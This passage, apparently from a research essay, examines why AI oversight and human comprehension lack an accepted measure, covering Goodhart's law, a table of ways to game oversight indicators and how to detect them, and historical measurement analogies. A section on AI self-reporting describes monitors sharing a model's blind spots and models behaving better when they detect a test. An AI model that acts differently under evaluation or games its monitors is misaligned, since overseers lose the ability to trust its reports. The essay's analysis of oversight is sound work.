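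Rapid change is a weaker reason for lacking an accepted measure than it seems, because statisticians can already link a series when the thing they measure changes. Suppose an agency replaces an old test with a new one and gives staff both in the same year. They average 70 on the old test and 60 on the new. If they average 57 on the new test a year later, their score has fallen by 5 percent, which corresponds to 66.5 on the old scale. Government statisticians use a similar method when people stop buying one product and start buying another. Linking test scores this way works as long as both tests measure roughly the same ability.

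### Evidence spread across fields

The researchers who study relevant questions rarely work together. Psychologists study pilots and plant operators, lawyers study what counts as a decision or an explanation, economists study wages and shared knowledge, and computer scientists study models and code. They also use the same words to mean different things. In computer science, "scalable oversight" usually means training AI systems with limited human supervision. Bodkin and colleagues found no literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output.

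Having to draw on several fields slows the work, but by itself it doesn't explain much about why no measure has been accepted. Measures of poverty and public health also draw on several fields, and someone paid to combine those fields' work, usually because a government needed the result.

### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The later, better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

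This can happen without any cheating. Suppose an agency rewards the offices that score highest on a test of understanding. Real understanding varies between offices with a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck on the day adds random error of the same size. The share of an office's lead that is real, on average, is

real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance) = 25 ÷ (25 + 25) = 1/2

By picking the offices with the highest scores, the agency also picked the luckiest ones, so an office that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average.

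Deliberate gaming makes the problem worse. Every kind of indicator has a cheap way to improve it on paper:

| Indicator | How to improve it on paper | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed share | Open every file for a few seconds | Seed errors and see whether reviewers stop them |
| Override rate | Reverse a few harmless decisions each week | Have experts re-decide the reversed cases |
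| Catch rate | Plant obvious errors, or warn reviewers | Choose the errors and dates without telling managers |
| Unaided check | Name the best-informed person as responsible for everything | Pick people from the logs of who approved the work |
| Prediction score | Test mostly routine cases | Fix the mix of cases in advance |
| Register coverage | Enter the harmless systems and call the rest "software tools" | Compare the register with procurement records |
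| Time to explanation | Publish a quick, vague account | Ask independent experts whether they accept it |
| Success of appeals | Settle strong cases before anyone counts them | Re-examine decisions that nobody appealed |
| Fallback drill | Hold it in a quiet week with extra staff | Choose the week at random |

Some proposed measures would be easy to game. In *Memetic Capture*, human oversight of what people get to see counts as meaningful if someone has the authority to override the algorithm and documented overrides exceed a minimum rate. Reviewers could exceed that rate by overriding the algorithm at random.

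The catch rate is harder to fake, but it will be too high if reviewers learn to recognise planted errors. Suppose they recognise half of the планted errors and stop all of those, but catch only 30 percent of the rest, the same share as for real errors. Their measured catch rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65 percent, more than double the real one. Another commenter on the forum post warned that tests of overseers also miss failures caused by an institution's incentives, such as managers who won't act on a warning because they fear legal liability.

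Outsiders can limit gaming by collecting some of the data themselves, changing the questions, and pairing measures that are hard to improve together, such as the unreviewed share and the catch rate. It also helps not to tie rewards or punishments to the results. But people have little reason to fund or publish a measure unless it affects decisions, and if it does, they have a reason to game it.

### AI systems that report on themselves

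Gaming is harder to detect when AI systems collect and summarise the evidence about AI. If an agency's system gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong, and a second model checks them all but misses a tenth of the errors, the reported error rate is 4.5 percent. If half of the errors instead come from a blind spot that both models share, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and the reported rate falls to 2.25 percent. A board that sees only the reports would prefer the checker that misses more errors.

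This can happen without either model intending it. A company that adjusts its models until the monitoring reports look good may get models that behave better, or models whose bad behaviour the monitors don't detect. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, as an official might during an inspection. Unlike most officials, though, models may write the reports used to assess them.

AI already helps produce much of the evidence about AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC used AI to help prepare its framework for examining AI. Field and colleagues had Claude classify their interviewees' views for the charts in their paper. The paper's abstract reports that 20 of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, while Bodkin and colleagues count 14 in one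 of the charts who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The two counts may use different standards. Field and colleagues also told participants that they would delete the transcripts after the research, which protects participants' privacy but will prevent anyone from repeating the classification.

A partial remedy is for people to rate a random sample of the original records before they see the AI's ratings. A sample of the AI's summaries wouldn't show them what the AI had left out. If people and the AI disagree on 40 of 400 records, the agency can estimate how far off its totals are. It would have to repeat the check after every update to the model.

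### Doubts about red lines

Even a trustworthy measure doesn't show when to act. Field and colleagues asked interviewees about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. The interviewees were divided, and even supporters of red lines saw problems with them.

One problem is specifying what to measure. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with losing control. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows exactly what counts, since ordinary programming tools already improve code automatically. Another researcher's suggested milestones show the same trade-off. One was a model that no longer reasons in readable text, which a company can check fairly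 easily. Another was a model that achieves things it is unable to explain to people, which is much closer to a loss of comprehension but would be very hard to prove.

Interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance, and they worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. A former researcher at a leading AI company saw some merit in crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

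Many preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, which would produce data without anyone having to agree on a limit. Bodkin and colleagues note the drawback that a published figure doesn't establish what value would be too high. Their audits avoid this problem by giving each team a pass or a fail, though someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

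The interviews are limited evidence. Only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part, they weren't a random sample, and the questions were about automated AI research, not human understanding in general. But the specification problem would apply to any alarm level for comprehension, because the figures that are easiest to define are often the easiest to improve without improving comprehension.

### Whether institutions will adapt anyway

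Some people doubt that a special measure is needed. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment are too smooth. In similar scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, feedback worsens the decline but never slows it, and people are mostly onlookers.

Past resistance to new technology is a reason to expect more. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries will also respond differently, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and China's government controls it more tightly. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI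 could cause enough conflict to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

This is a good criticism of anyone who predicts a steady decline, but a less convincing reason not to measure. People resist what they notice, such as losing a job, but a reviewer who stops checking may just find work easier. Protests could slow the spread of AI while people kept losing their understanding of the systems already in use. If many outcomes are possible, indicators would also help people see which one was becoming more likely.

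Bank supervision gives some support to the view that ordinary institutions will adapt. In June 2026, American supervisors were asking banks to map where they used AI in areas such as lending, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October they were asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut down autonomous systems. The OCC's framework followed in November. The supervisors did this without an accepted measure of comprehension. But they were still asking basic questions about systems that banks had already adopted, and Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that adoption often outpaces controls.

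Jedlička concedes that past success may be misleading. Societies have often corrected their mistakes with technology, but only those that survived could report it. Some dangers also become clear only after people depend on the technology, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate.

The case against waiting for proof depends on how long it takes to restore understanding. Suppose an agency loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year, needs three years of data to be sure that understanding is falling, and then needs four years to train replacements. By the time the replacements are ready, only 48 percent of the experienced staff are left (0.9⁷). Someone could make a similar argument about almost any fear, though, so the downsides of acting matter too. It is a good argument for seeding a few hundred errors a year, which would find ordinary mistakes anyway, but a much weaker one for halting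 the use of AI agents.

### How other contested ideas got measures

National income was once just as hard to measure. During the Great Depression, American officials had to judge the economy from partial data such as share prices and railway freight. In 1932 the Senate asked for estimates of national income, and a team under the economist Simon Kuznets reported in 1934 that it had roughly halved since 1929. Governments then needed such figures to plan for the Second World War, and in 1953 the United Nations published a standard system for calculating them.

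Economists hadn't agreed on what national income should measure. Kuznets warned against using it to measure welfare and wanted to leave out armaments, but the official accounts included them. The accounts still leave out most unpaid housework. Statisticians could produce comparable figures because they adopted a common convention, and governments kept funding the work because they used the figures for budgets and taxes.

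The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, measures democracy, a concept that is even more disputed. It publishes separate indices for several definitions of democracy, such as one based on elections and another that adds limits on government power. For many questions, about five experts rate each country in each year. A statistical model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, partly by using their ratings of the same imaginary countries. V-Dem publishes uncertainty ranges with the results. Research foundations and other funders pay for regular updates, and thousands of researchers use the data.

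Auditors could borrow much of this method. Several experts could judge how well outsiders can understand each agency, and all of them could rate the same invented agency so that the auditors could correct for how strictly each expert rates. V-Dem also extended its data back in time, in many cases to 1789, because historians know a good deal about old elections. Reconstructing what a benefits office understood in 2015 would be much harder.

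Both measures are disputed. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less democratic decline than experts' ratings do. Countries also manipulate their national income figures. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about a third. National income remains useful partly because outsiders can check it in this way.

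The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared how easy each country made it to run a business, failed even though it had a sponsor, a definition, yearly data collection and plenty of use. Governments set themselves targets for rising in the ranking. The bank dropped it in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure from senior managers. One change kept China in 78th place when it should have been 85th.

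Comprehension already has working definitions at least as clear as those early ones, but it lacks a sponsor that needs the data every year and can make organisations supply it. Bank supervisors may be the closest candidates, since they already visit banks regularly and ask who can intervene in an AI system. If examiners also tested a few of the people named and recorded the results in the same form each year, they would soon have a usable series. The examiners would have to choose whom to test, because banks would otherwise send their best-prepared staff.
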